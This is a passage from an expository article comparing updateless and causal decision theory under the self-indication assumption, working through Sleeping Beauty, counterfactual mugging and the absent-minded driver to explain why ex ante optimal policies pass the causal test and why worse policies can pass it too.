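# Updateless decision theory and causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption

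## The decision theories and the question of where one is

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two accounts of how a rational agent should choose. A CDT agent considers only what its present act will cause. A UDT agent works out which policy looked best before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. The two theories disagree about some puzzles involving predictors, copies and lost memories. Much of the disagreement disappears once the CDT agent allows that it might be one of the copies and counts the copies using the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule from the philosophy of probability.

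### Acts as causes and acts as evidence

Most decision theories start from expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. These probabilities must somehow depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying for an exam is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

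Evidential decision theory (EDT) handles this with ordinary conditional probability. Writing *a* for an act and *s* for a state of the world:

EDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

An EDT agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. That fixes the student's mistake, but conditional probability registers correlation whether or not any causal influence lies behind it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more likely, though the first toss does nothing to the second. CDT leaves evidence of that kind out. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981:

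CDT: EU(a) = Σₖ P(k) · U(k, a)

Each *k* is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act, and the probability of *k* stays the same whichever act the agent considers. A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same operation on a causal graph, where one cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's act, sets the act directly, and follows the effects forward.

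The two formulas recommend different acts when an agent faces a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the twins sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. A CDT agent has some credence *q* that her twin cooperates, and her own act does not change it. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*q*. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so defecting is $1,000 better for every value of *q*. An EDT agent who is certain that the twins will act alike compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the twin.

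EDT looks worse in the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Refraining is evidence of not having the lesion, so on the standard reading an EDT agent refrains, giving up a pleasure without reducing its risk of cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Defenders of EDT have built versions that smoke too, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these versions make the same choice as CDT in Newcomb's problem.

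### Choosing before the observation

CDT and EDT agents both update their probabilities on what they observe and then choose the act that seems best. The ex ante optimal policy, which has the highest expected utility as judged before the problem begins, can require a different act.

The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces to a post by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100. An agent with a policy of paying ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent with a policy of refusing keeps its $100 either way. But once the coin has landed heads, paying appears only to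 lose the agent $100, and both CDT and EDT agents that update on the result refuse.

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the online forum where the theory began, treats this as a case of dynamic inconsistency, because the agent now declines a payment it would have agreed to beforehand. The entry also gives a more familiar case, in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If he believes her, he does not steal, and she loses nothing by making the threat. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so a CDT agent in her position lets the matter drop, and Bob can foresee this.

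UDT removes the inconsistency by moving the choice to the front:

UDT: π* = the policy π that maximises E[U | π]

Here the policy π assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and the expectation uses the prior, the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under this prior, without first updating on what it sees, so it pays Omega.

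The bar in E[U | π] means that one conditions on the policy evidentially, so whatever goes along with having the policy, including a prediction of it, counts for or against it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define ex ante utility this way because the commitment a CDT agent considers best depends on when it is asked. If Omega predicts from a detailed scan of the agent, a CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, since the commitment will cause a favourable prediction. The same agent will refuse to commit if asked after the scan, even while the coin is still hidden.

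### Where UDT came from

Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, set out the idea on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). The forum had been discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had not yet published in detail, and Dai tried to put together an alternative from the available pieces. The name "updateless" came later.

Dai's agent is a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places. Since the agent may not know which world-program is the real one, it has a whole list of them, with preferences over how each of them runs. To choose, it asks how the programs on the list would run if S returned Y on input X, and does this for each possible Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's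 Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out:

UDT 1.0: EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a list of execution histories, one for each program, and M is the probability of that list if the algorithm answers X with Y. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it would work.

An updateless agent does not set a world's probability to zero when its observation rules that world out. If a world-program never calls S with input X and has no logical link to what S would return, it runs the same way whatever Y is, so it does not affect the comparison between outputs. The agent therefore still responds to evidence. In Dai's second example, the agent must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. Its best output is a probability of 1/2 for red when the record is empty and 4/9 when the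 record shows one red ball. A Bayesian would reach the same numbers by updating. The two methods give different answers only where an act in one branch affects how the agent fares in another, as in counterfactual mugging.

In February 2010 Dai reported a fault in this first version. It picks an output for the input at hand and takes the outputs for other inputs as something to estimate. LessWrong gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. There is a catch: a simulation determines what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ the agent gets nothing. An agent that sees heads, and expects that on tails it would have taken $10, does best to take $10. If it makes the corresponding estimate on tails, it has locked itself into the smaller prize. UDT 1.1 ranks entire mappings *f*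 from inputs to outputs:

UDT 1.1: EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The second version chooses the best mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, then returns the output that mapping assigns to the input it gets. The best mapping here is "take $20 on heads and on tails", so the agent always takes $20. The policy formula in the previous section describes this version.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the mathematical function that its decision procedure computes, wherever that function is computed. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must return the same answer to the same sum even though neither influences the other. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's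 dilemma, because the twin computes the same function, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion does not. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends both choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post among earlier ideas that resemble their own. The main technical difference is in how to interpret the supposition that a function returns a different output. FDT treats it as a kind of intervention, as CDT does with physical acts, whereas Dai, by Soares's account, would rather use evidential conditioning under logical uncertainty.

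### Sleeping Beauty

An agent that may have copies, or that forgets, can know everything about how the world is laid out and still not know its own place in it. Beliefs about that place are called self-locating beliefs. The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers generally discuss in the form Adam Elga gave it in 2000.

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

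Under SIA, credence in being at a given point is proportional to the expected number of times an agent with one's observation stands there. Cooper and colleagues, who use the name "generalised thirding", give the formula

P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)]

where #(s) is the number of such occasions at point *s*, and the sum runs over all the points where the agent might be. Beauty has three candidates: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. Each has an expected count of 1/2, because each happens exactly once if the coin falls the right way and otherwise not at all. The total is 3/2. Each point gets (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3, so her credence in heads is 1/3 and her credence in tails is 2/3.

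The version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) that matters for decision theory is the minimal-reference-class version. It keeps the probability of each history that contains one's observation, then divides it equally among the instances in that history that have the observation. An instance is one occasion on which the agent, a copy of it or a simulation of it chooses. Both of Beauty's histories contain a waking, so both keep their probability of 1/2. The one instance in the heads history gets the whole 1/2, and the two in the tails history get 1/4 each, so her credence in heads is 1/2.

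Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call this rule "generalized double halving" in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. It is "double" because Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 after the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. The rule gives 1/2 the second time because each history contains exactly one instance who hears this news. If she had instead conditioned her earlier credences on it, she would have moved to 2/3, because she had assigned 1/2 to Monday after heads and 1/4 to Monday after tails. With SIA, the news raises her credence from 1/3 to 1/2, as conditioning would.

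An argument for 1/2 is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. An argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment is run many times, only a third of all wakings follow heads. The first argument uses the history as its unit and the second uses the waking, and neither side has found a neutral reason to prefer its own unit. Conitzer notes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that the controversy remains significant. He examines a natural attempt to settle it by turning the puzzle into a choice and seeing which beliefs lead to sensible acts.

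Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Always buying at price *c* loses *c* on heads and gains 2(1 − *c*) on tails, so it breaks even at *c* = 2/3. A causal agent who considers only the ticket in front of her will pay up to 2/3 if she follows SIA, but only up to 1/2 if she follows SSA. SIA's match with the break-even price supports pairing it with CDT. It is weaker as an argument about what Beauty ought to *believe*, because a halfer can reply that a bet she makes twice on tails and once on heads is a poor measure of her confidence.

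### Policies an agent can stick to

The ticket is an easy case because its value at one waking does not depend on what Beauty does at the other. In a harder case, she wins $100 on tails if she presses a button on exactly one of her two wakings, and nothing on heads. Whether she should press now depends on whether she presses at the other waking. CDT alone does not determine what she should expect about that, so a causal agent needs some expectation about its own actions elsewhere before it can choose.

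Cooper and colleagues supply that expectation by means of the policy under test. Assume that the agent follows policy π at every other choice point. Then

EU(a, π) = Σₛ P(s | π) · E[U if the agent does *a* at *s* and follows π everywhere else]

The credences also depend on the policy π, since it can affect how often the agent arrives at a given point. A policy is stable, or ratifiable, if every act it gives positive probability is among the best by this measure. An agent who expects to follow a stable policy everywhere else sees no reason to deviate from it now. A CDT+SIA policy is one that is stable for a causal agent whose beliefs about where it is come from SIA.

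Beauty cannot tell her wakings apart, so her policy is a single number *p*, the probability of pressing. If *p* is above 1/2, she will probably press at the other waking and does better to hold off now, while if *p* is below 1/2, she does better to press. The only stable policy is therefore *p* = 1/2, where she has nothing to gain by changing. This is also the ex ante optimal policy, since her expected prize is 100*p*(1 − *p*) dollars, which peaks at $25 when *p* = 1/2. If Beauty could not randomise, no policy would be stable, which is why work in this area usually allows an agent to toss a mental coin. Other problems have several stable policies, much as a game can have several equilibria.

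### The puzzle

A UDT agent doesn't need most of this apparatus. It compares policies from outside the problem, so it never needs a credence that today is Monday. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, puts it this way: "You're all your copies at once." A CDT+SIA agent instead uses its observation as evidence to form a view about where it is, then counts only what this one act will cause from there.

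In counterfactual mugging, however, Omega might make its prediction on tails by simulating the agent and showing the simulation a coin that has landed heads. An agent who sees heads may then be the real one, after a real toss of heads, or the simulated one, after a toss of tails. The expected number of each is 1/2, so SIA gives the two possibilities equal credence. If the agent is real, paying costs $100. If it is the simulation and cares about the real agent's balance, paying causes a gain of $10,000. The causal agent therefore values paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 more than refusing. The updateless calculation gave the same difference, $5,050 − $100 = $4,950.

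The agreement extends well beyond this example. Cooper and colleagues restate Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's 1997 theorem that every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT+SIA policy as long as only exact copies of the agent depend on its decision. The reason is not obvious, since the updateless agent never considers where it is, while the CDT+SIA agent bases its whole choice on where it thinks it is.

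## Why updateless policies pass the causal test

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) came to their theorem through a puzzle about a forgetful driver whose plan is sound but seems to become a bad choice as soon as he has to carry it out. The puzzle is small enough to solve by hand, and the general proof follows the same reasoning.

### The absent-minded driver

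A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, Y. The first exit, X, leads into a disastrous area, and if he passes both he will have to spend the night in a motel at the end of the road. He knows that he is absent-minded, and that when he reaches an exit he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. His utility is 0 if he exits at X, 4 if he exits at Y, and 1 if he never exits.

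Suppose first that he can't randomise. If he plans to exit, he will exit at X, so his best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks X and Y are equally likely because he planned to continue, so exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to exit, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. But if he then infers that he would also have exited at any earlier intersection, he must be at X and should continue after all, so neither policy is stable.

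Randomising gives him a better plan. Let p be the probability that he continues, with a fresh random draw at each intersection. Seen from the bar, his expected payoff is

U(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A plain coin toss would give him 1.25.

Now put him at an intersection with some policy p. He is certain to pass X and he reaches Y with probability p, so SIA weights the two places in the ratio 1 : p. A causal agent then works out what continuing *here* would bring about, on the assumption that he continues with probability p at any other intersection. At X, exiting pays 0, while continuing takes him to Y, where he can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. At Y, continuing pays 1 and exiting pays 4, so continuing costs him 3. The weighted advantage of continuing is

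1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p

which is zero at p = 2/3. If p is lower than that, the driver prefers to continue, and if it is higher he prefers to exit. The only policy he can stick to is the one he would have chosen at the bar.

Dividing the weights by 1 + p turns them into probabilities, but this rescales the values of both acts equally, so the comparison doesn't change. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* uses q for the policy to distinguish it from the present choice, and finds that the expected payoff changes with the present choice at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is again zero at 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein check the result numerically. With p = 2/3, the driver's credence is 3/5 in X and 2/5 in Y. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

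The driver expected 4/3 at the bar but expects 8/5 at an intersection, because SIA then gives more weight to journeys that pass through both intersections, and every journey that pays anything does so. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would now refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip, though he would have thought it a fair price before he set out. The higher expectation doesn't undermine the causal test, because the test compares two acts under the same credences.

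### Two ways to miss the answer

The agreement depends on SIA. Under SSA, the driver assigns to X the whole probability 1 − p of a trip that ends there, and divides the probability p of a trip that reaches both intersections equally between them. His credence in X is therefore 1 − p/2, and the causal comparison becomes

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − (p/2) × 3 = 0

This simplifies to 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0, whose relevant solution is p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. If the driver set out with the better policy p = 2/3, he would have a credence of only 1/3 in being at Y, and continuing would look better than exiting by 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3. The ex ante optimal policy fails the test, as Piccione and Rubinstein noted for beliefs of this type. (SSA does lead to 2/3 here if one pairs it with EDT.)

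The driver can also go wrong with SIA credences, if he thinks of himself as changing p at this intersection and at any later one together. Let α be his credence in X. A new probability r would then be worth

α(4r − 3r²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3r)

Starting from the optimal policy, with α = 3/5, he would want to switch to r = 1/3. He is content with his existing policy only if r = p when α = 1/(1 + p), which requires 4 − 9p = 0, so p = 4/9. The correct equation was 4 − 6p = 0. The extra 3p appears because this driver counts the loss from continuing at Y twice, once in what he expects from X and again for the possibility that he is at Y now.

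| Credences | What the driver takes his choice to change | Stable p | Payoff seen from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | His act at this intersection | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SSA | His act at this intersection | About 0.74 | 1.32 |
| SIA | His p here and at any later intersection | 4/9 | 1.19 |

### What the driver controls

Piccione and Rubinstein took the conflict between 2/3 and 4/9 seriously, and the journal published several responses in the same issue as their paper. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but denied that there was any paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there, but he knows that the same reasoning will persuade him at both, so his beliefs have to fit his policy.

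Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that holding the driver's other choice fixed was a plausible assumption but not a compulsory one. They asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event, and as no evidence about what he will do at the next intersection, when he will face identical circumstances there. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same about the twin prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair question to put to CDT, but it is less of a problem for the theorem, which concerns what a causal agent would do. The driver's act at X affects whether he gets to Y, but not how he chooses there, since he won't remember it. A CDT agent therefore holds the other choice fixed.

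Their reply also contains a test that seems to favour 4/9. A program computes the driver's policy whenever he reaches an intersection. He can type "Y" to accept its output, or "N" to erase the program and from then on continue with some fixed probability p\*. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that a rational driver should type "Y" whatever p\* is. But if the program returns 2/3 and p\* is 1/3, typing "N" is worth 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 9/5, while typing "Y" is worth only 8/5. Only a program that returns 4/9 would pass for every p\*.

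However, the keyboard changes the problem by allowing one rule to govern X and another to govern Y. If p\* = 1/3 and the driver plans at the bar to type "N" with probability n whenever the question comes up, his expected payoff is 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3. This peaks at 1.375 when n = 1/4, compared with 1.333 if he always types "Y". So even the best plan made in advance involves typing "N" some of the time. At n = 1/4, a causal agent with SIA credences is also indifferent between the two keys, so the test gives no reason to prefer 4/9. This is a second example in which planning ahead and causal reasoning agree, once both take account of the same options.

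Itzhak Gilboa's response treats the driver as two agents who are equally likely to come first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to continue with probability 2/3. Without that restriction, there is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2. A single driver can't achieve this because he can't know which agent he is. The comparison still suggests why the theorem should hold. The agents want the same outcome, so if they have found the best behaviour they can share, neither should be able to improve it by making a small change alone.

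An updateless agent avoids the dispute. In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai (2009) asks why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute his plan at each intersection. In Dai's version, the driver is a program that receives a random string and returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings, because this maximises the average payoff. A commenter concedes that the method, which does not use a probability of being at X, is rather unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. The theorem adds a set of beliefs under which a causal agent would accept the same policy.

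### Memoryless Cartesian environments

Jessica Taylor gave the theorem a general setting in 2016, which she called a memoryless Cartesian environment. It consists of

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state and some of which end the problem;
- a set of acts and a set of observations;
- a rule m(s) for what the agent observes in state s;
- a probability t(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent does *a* in state s;
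- a utility for each final state.

At each step, the agent observes m(s) and draws an act from its policy for that observation, and the world moves to a new state. The process ends when the world reaches a final state.

The environment is called memoryless because the choice may depend only on the current observation. An agent with memory still fits if its observation includes its memories. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp line between the agent and the world, since the agent's policy makes a difference only through its acts at the listed states. If a predictor runs a copy of the agent, the environment must include the copy's choice as a separate state, with the same observation as the original.

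The absent-minded driver problem has two states, X and Y, in which the driver observes the same thing, and three final states worth 0, 4 and 1. Counterfactual mugging with a simulated agent also fits, with one state for the real agent's choice and another for the simulation's. The real and simulated agents observe the same thing.

Three quantities describe how a policy π fares in such an environment. V(s) is the expected utility of continuing from state s under π, so V at the starting state is simply the ex ante utility U(π). The second is the value of doing *a* on this one occasion and following π ever after:

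Q(s, a) = Σ t(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Finally, F(s) is the expected number of visits to s. For the driver, F(X) = 1 and F(Y) = p, while Q(X, continue) = 4 − 3p and Q(Y, continue) = 1.

SIA credences follow directly from the visits. If the agent sees *o*, its credence in being at a state s that looks like *o* is

P(s | o) = F(s) / N(o)

where N(o) is the expected number of times that it sees *o* in total. Piccione and Rubinstein justified the rule by long-run frequencies. If a driver made the trip over and over with the same policy, this would be the proportion of his arrivals at an intersection that were arrivals at X.

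In this notation, a causal agent that sees *o* assigns act *a* the value Σ P(s | o) · Q(s, a), where the sum is over the states in which the agent would see *o*.

### The proof

Take any policy π, an observation *o* that the agent has some chance of making, and two acts *a* and *b*, where π gives *b* positive probability at *o*. Let π′ be the policy that moves a small probability ε from *b* to *a* whenever the agent sees *o*, and is otherwise the same as π. The proof calculates the difference in ex ante utility between π′ and π.

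We can change π into π′ one decision at a time. Imagine an agent that follows π′ for its first *k* decisions and π for the rest. When *k* is 0, it follows π throughout, and as *k* grows, its behaviour approaches π′. Raising *k* by one changes the policy at one more decision. If the agent faces that decision in a state s that looks like *o*, it does *a* instead of *b* with probability ε, and it follows π afterwards. The change is then worth ε[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]. If the state doesn't look like *o*, nothing changes.

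To get the total, one adds up these amounts over all the decisions the agent might face. A state s contributes once for each expected visit. The visits are those the agent makes under π′, because it has followed π′ up to that point:

U(π′) − U(π) = ε Σ F′(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

F′(s) is the expected number of visits to s under π′, and the sum covers the states that look like *o*. The equation is exact. As ε shrinks, the two policies become more alike and F′(s) approaches F(s), so the rate of change at ε = 0 is

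dU/dε = Σ F(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

And since F(s) = N(o) · P(s | o), this equals

dU/dε = N(o) × [causal value of *a* − causal value of *b*]

with SIA credences on the right-hand side. A small change to the whole policy therefore improves it, seen from the beginning, exactly when a causal agent on the spot would prefer *a* to *b*.

To prove the theorem, suppose that π is ex ante optimal but a causal agent with SIA credences sees a reason to deviate from it. Then at some observation, π gives positive probability to an act *b* although another act *a* has a higher causal value. By the last equation, moving a little probability from *b* to *a* would raise ex ante utility, which contradicts the optimality of π.

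In the driver's case one can see what the causal agent leaves out. If he raises his probability of continuing from p to p + ε, his payoff changes by

ε(4 − 3p) + ε(p + ε)(−3) = ε(4 − 6p) − 3ε²

The term 3ε² comes from trips on which the change affects what he does at both intersections. A causal agent considers one change at a time, so it misses this term. The omission would matter a good deal for a large enough ε, but ε² shrinks much faster than ε, and a very small change almost never affects both decisions on the same trip. Tewolde and colleagues interpret the effect of a causal deviation, multiplied by the expected number of visits, as the dominant effect of a small deviation that the agent makes everywhere it has the same observation.

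The causal agent misses nothing when no history contains more than one instance. In counterfactual mugging, the coin alone determines which of the two choices occurs, so F is 1/2 for both under every policy. The equation therefore holds for a complete switch from refusing to paying as well as for a small one, which is why the causal and updateless calculations for that problem gave the same dollar value. In the driver's problem, the two calculations recommend the same policy but assign it different values.

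The proof doesn't cover observations the agent never makes under π. If N(o) is zero, a small change to what the agent would do at *o* has no first-order effect on U, and the SIA formula for credences divides by zero. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore apply their test only at points the agent has some chance of reaching.

### Where the count comes from

Piccione and Rubinstein's own proof of their Proposition 3 is different and makes the role of SIA easier to see. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the moves in it. If the agent does *a* three times with the same observation, the probability of *a* appears in that product to the third power. Ex ante utility is therefore a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and we can find small improvements by differentiating it.

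The derivative of p³ is 3p², and the 3 is the number of occasions on which the agent did *a*. By the product rule, this derivative is a sum of three terms, each of which varies one occurrence of the act and keeps the other two fixed. A causal agent likewise varies one occurrence when it considers changing only its present act. To recover the derivative, it has to give each occasion its full weight, as SIA does. A causal agent that uses SSA gives too little weight to histories in which it acts often. This is why the driver with SSA credences underestimates his chance of being at Y and continues too readily.

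An example from Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) illustrates the same count with a simple purchase. A car passes through intersection X and then, if it continues, intersection Y. It continues past each with probability 1/2. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the trip ends beyond Y. A ticket bought at the start has a 1/4 chance of winning and loses $5 on average. But a passenger who can't tell the intersections apart, and who buys a ticket at each one he reaches, makes an average profit of $5. His ticket at X still loses $5 on average, but a ticket at Y wins half the time and gains $20 on average. With SIA, the passenger gives Y a credence of 1/3 and expects to make 2/3 × (−$5) + 1/3 × $20, or about $3.33, on each ticket. He buys one and a half tickets on average, so his expected total profit is again $5.

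Several people have contributed to the result. Piccione and Rubinstein credit discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape their version. The philosopher Rachael Briggs connected it with Sleeping Beauty in 2010, showing that CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA both agree with the ex ante optimal policy in a class of such cases. Taylor's account of 2016 put the matter in terms of UDT. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then gave an explicit characterisation in 2022, which Cooper and colleagues restate for problems in which the agent always has the same observation. For each act *a*, consider moving the policy slightly in the direction of always doing *a*:

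D_a U(π) = the limit of [U(π + ε(a − π)) − U(π)] / ε as ε goes to 0

A policy is a CDT+SIA policy if and only if D_a U(π) ≤ 0 for every act *a*. In the driver's problem, his payoff changes at a rate of (1 − p)(4 − 6p) as he moves towards "always continue" and −p(4 − 6p) as he moves towards "always exit". Both rates are zero at p = 2/3, and at any other p one of them is positive.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any number of observations, the CDT+SIA policies are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the problem of maximising U. These points satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints, which here are that probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. One can therefore search for such a policy without calculating any self-locating beliefs, by using gradient methods to adjust the probabilities step by step in whatever direction raises U. However,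 meeting the first-order conditions doesn't guarantee a maximum, so a stable policy need not be optimal.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires that the agent can randomise and that its policy is the best of all the randomised ones. The best policy without randomisation can fail the test, as "always continue" does for the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which they attribute to John Isbell's 1957 work, that randomising can beat the best fixed policy only if the agent can have the same observation twice in one history. Where that can't happen, an optimal fixed policy is also optimal among the randomised ones, so the theorem covers it. The agent also needs a new random draw on each occasion. If the driver tossed a coin once at the bar and followed the result all night, he would either exit at X or end up at the motel, and could never average more than 1. In their reply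 to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein object that rationality doesn't require an agent to have a randomising device. They are right, and for a driver without one the conflict between plan and choice remains.

The problem must also have a finite expected length. SIA divides by the expected number of visits, so it is undefined if that number is infinite. Cooper and colleagues assume that the problem ends with probability 1 from any state and under any policy, and they prove that its expected length is then finite. The driver's highway meets this condition. If he could circle a ring road forever, some of his policies would never produce a payoff, and neither V nor F would be well defined for them.

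The proof assumes that all the instances want the same thing. It adds up values of Q from different states, and the total represents a change in U only if each Q measures the same utility. The simulated agent in counterfactual mugging cared about the real agent's bank balance. If it had cared only about itself, paying would have gained it nothing, and the causal calculation would have been ½ × $0 − ½ × $100 = −$50, so the agent would refuse. The assumption is natural for the driver, because he is one person who wants to get home. It is also natural on Isbell's interpretation of these problems, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests and act on common instructions. The assumption is stronger for a simulation, which might care about its own life instead.

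Finally, observations must sort the states into separate groups, so that an agent in any state considers all the states in its group possible and no others. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a type of forgetfulness that breaks this rule. A driver might recognise the first intersection when he is there, but be unable at the second to tell which of the two he is at. Board studies such variants of the problem in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs one where the best plan fails the causal test. He also finds that in these variants an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

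## Why the causal test also passes worse policies

The theorem implies that an agent that follows the best policy has no causal reason to depart from it. But the same may be true of an agent that follows a much worse policy.

### A driver who should keep going

Dai gave an example in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), a post by the decision theorist Abram Demski. The road is the absent-minded driver's, with different payoffs. Exiting at X now pays 1, exiting at Y pays 0, and continuing past both pays 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

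U(p) = (1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

This is highest at p = 1, so he should always continue and collect 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. Then he never reaches Y, so when he finds himself at an intersection, he knows it is X. Exiting there gets him 1. If he continued, he would reach Y, where he expects to follow his policy, exit and get 0. So he exits at X, and p = 0 is stable. Dai asked whether this wasn't "just obviously crazy".

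For other values of p, SIA again weights X and Y in the ratio 1 : p. At X, continuing is worth 2p and exiting is worth 1. At Y, continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 0. The weighted advantage of continuing is

1 × (2p − 1) + p × 2 = 4p − 1

The driver prefers to exit when p is below 1/4 and to continue when it is above. At exactly 1/4 he is indifferent, so this policy is also stable and passes the causal test, as the best policy does. Its payoff is 0.875, the lowest of any policy on this road.

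The causal test passes worse policies because a causal agent leaves out the ε² term. If the driver moves from p = 0 to p = ε, his payoff changes by −ε + 2ε². He counts the loss of ε but not the gain of 2ε², which comes from trips on which he continues at both intersections. The change raises his payoff only when ε is above 1/2, so a policy that no small change can improve may still be worse than a very different one.

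Partners with the same goal can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two people each choose left or right, and each gets 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 if they differ. If each expects the other to go left, neither gains by switching alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a version with a single agent, who chooses twice and can't remember the first choice when making the second. They point out that the bad policy stays stable however much the prize of 2 is raised, so a stable policy can fall short of the best one by any amount. The same is true of Dai's road, where a driver who expected to exit at Y would still exit at X even if the motel at the end were worth a million.

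A stricter test would also require that no small change to the whole policy improves it. This would exclude p = 1/4 on Dai's road. It would also exclude "always exit" in another of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, a road with three identical exits where only the third pays anything, 6. If the driver continues with probability c, his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). Always exiting gives him nothing, but he has no causal reason to change, because continuing once would only take him to the second exit, which also pays nothing. Yet any c strictly between 0 and 1 would be better, and c = 2/3 would give him 8/9. The stricter test would still pass "always exit" on Dai's road, because small changes to that policy lower the expected payoff there.

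### Demski's equation and Dai's correction

Demski had spent about two years arguing that causal and evidential decision theory agree when decision problems are described carefully enough. In the 2019 post he proposed that Taylor's memoryless Cartesian environments could extend this agreement to UDT. He knew that the optimal policies were only a subset of the CDT+SIA policies, and he attributed the difference to UDT's ability to coordinate with itself. On this view, UDT 1.0 was the same as CDT with SIA, and UDT 1.1 was CDT with SIA "+coordination". Oesterheld had found a similar result for EDT with SSA, so Demski added that result and shortened the equation to "CDT=EDT=UDT".

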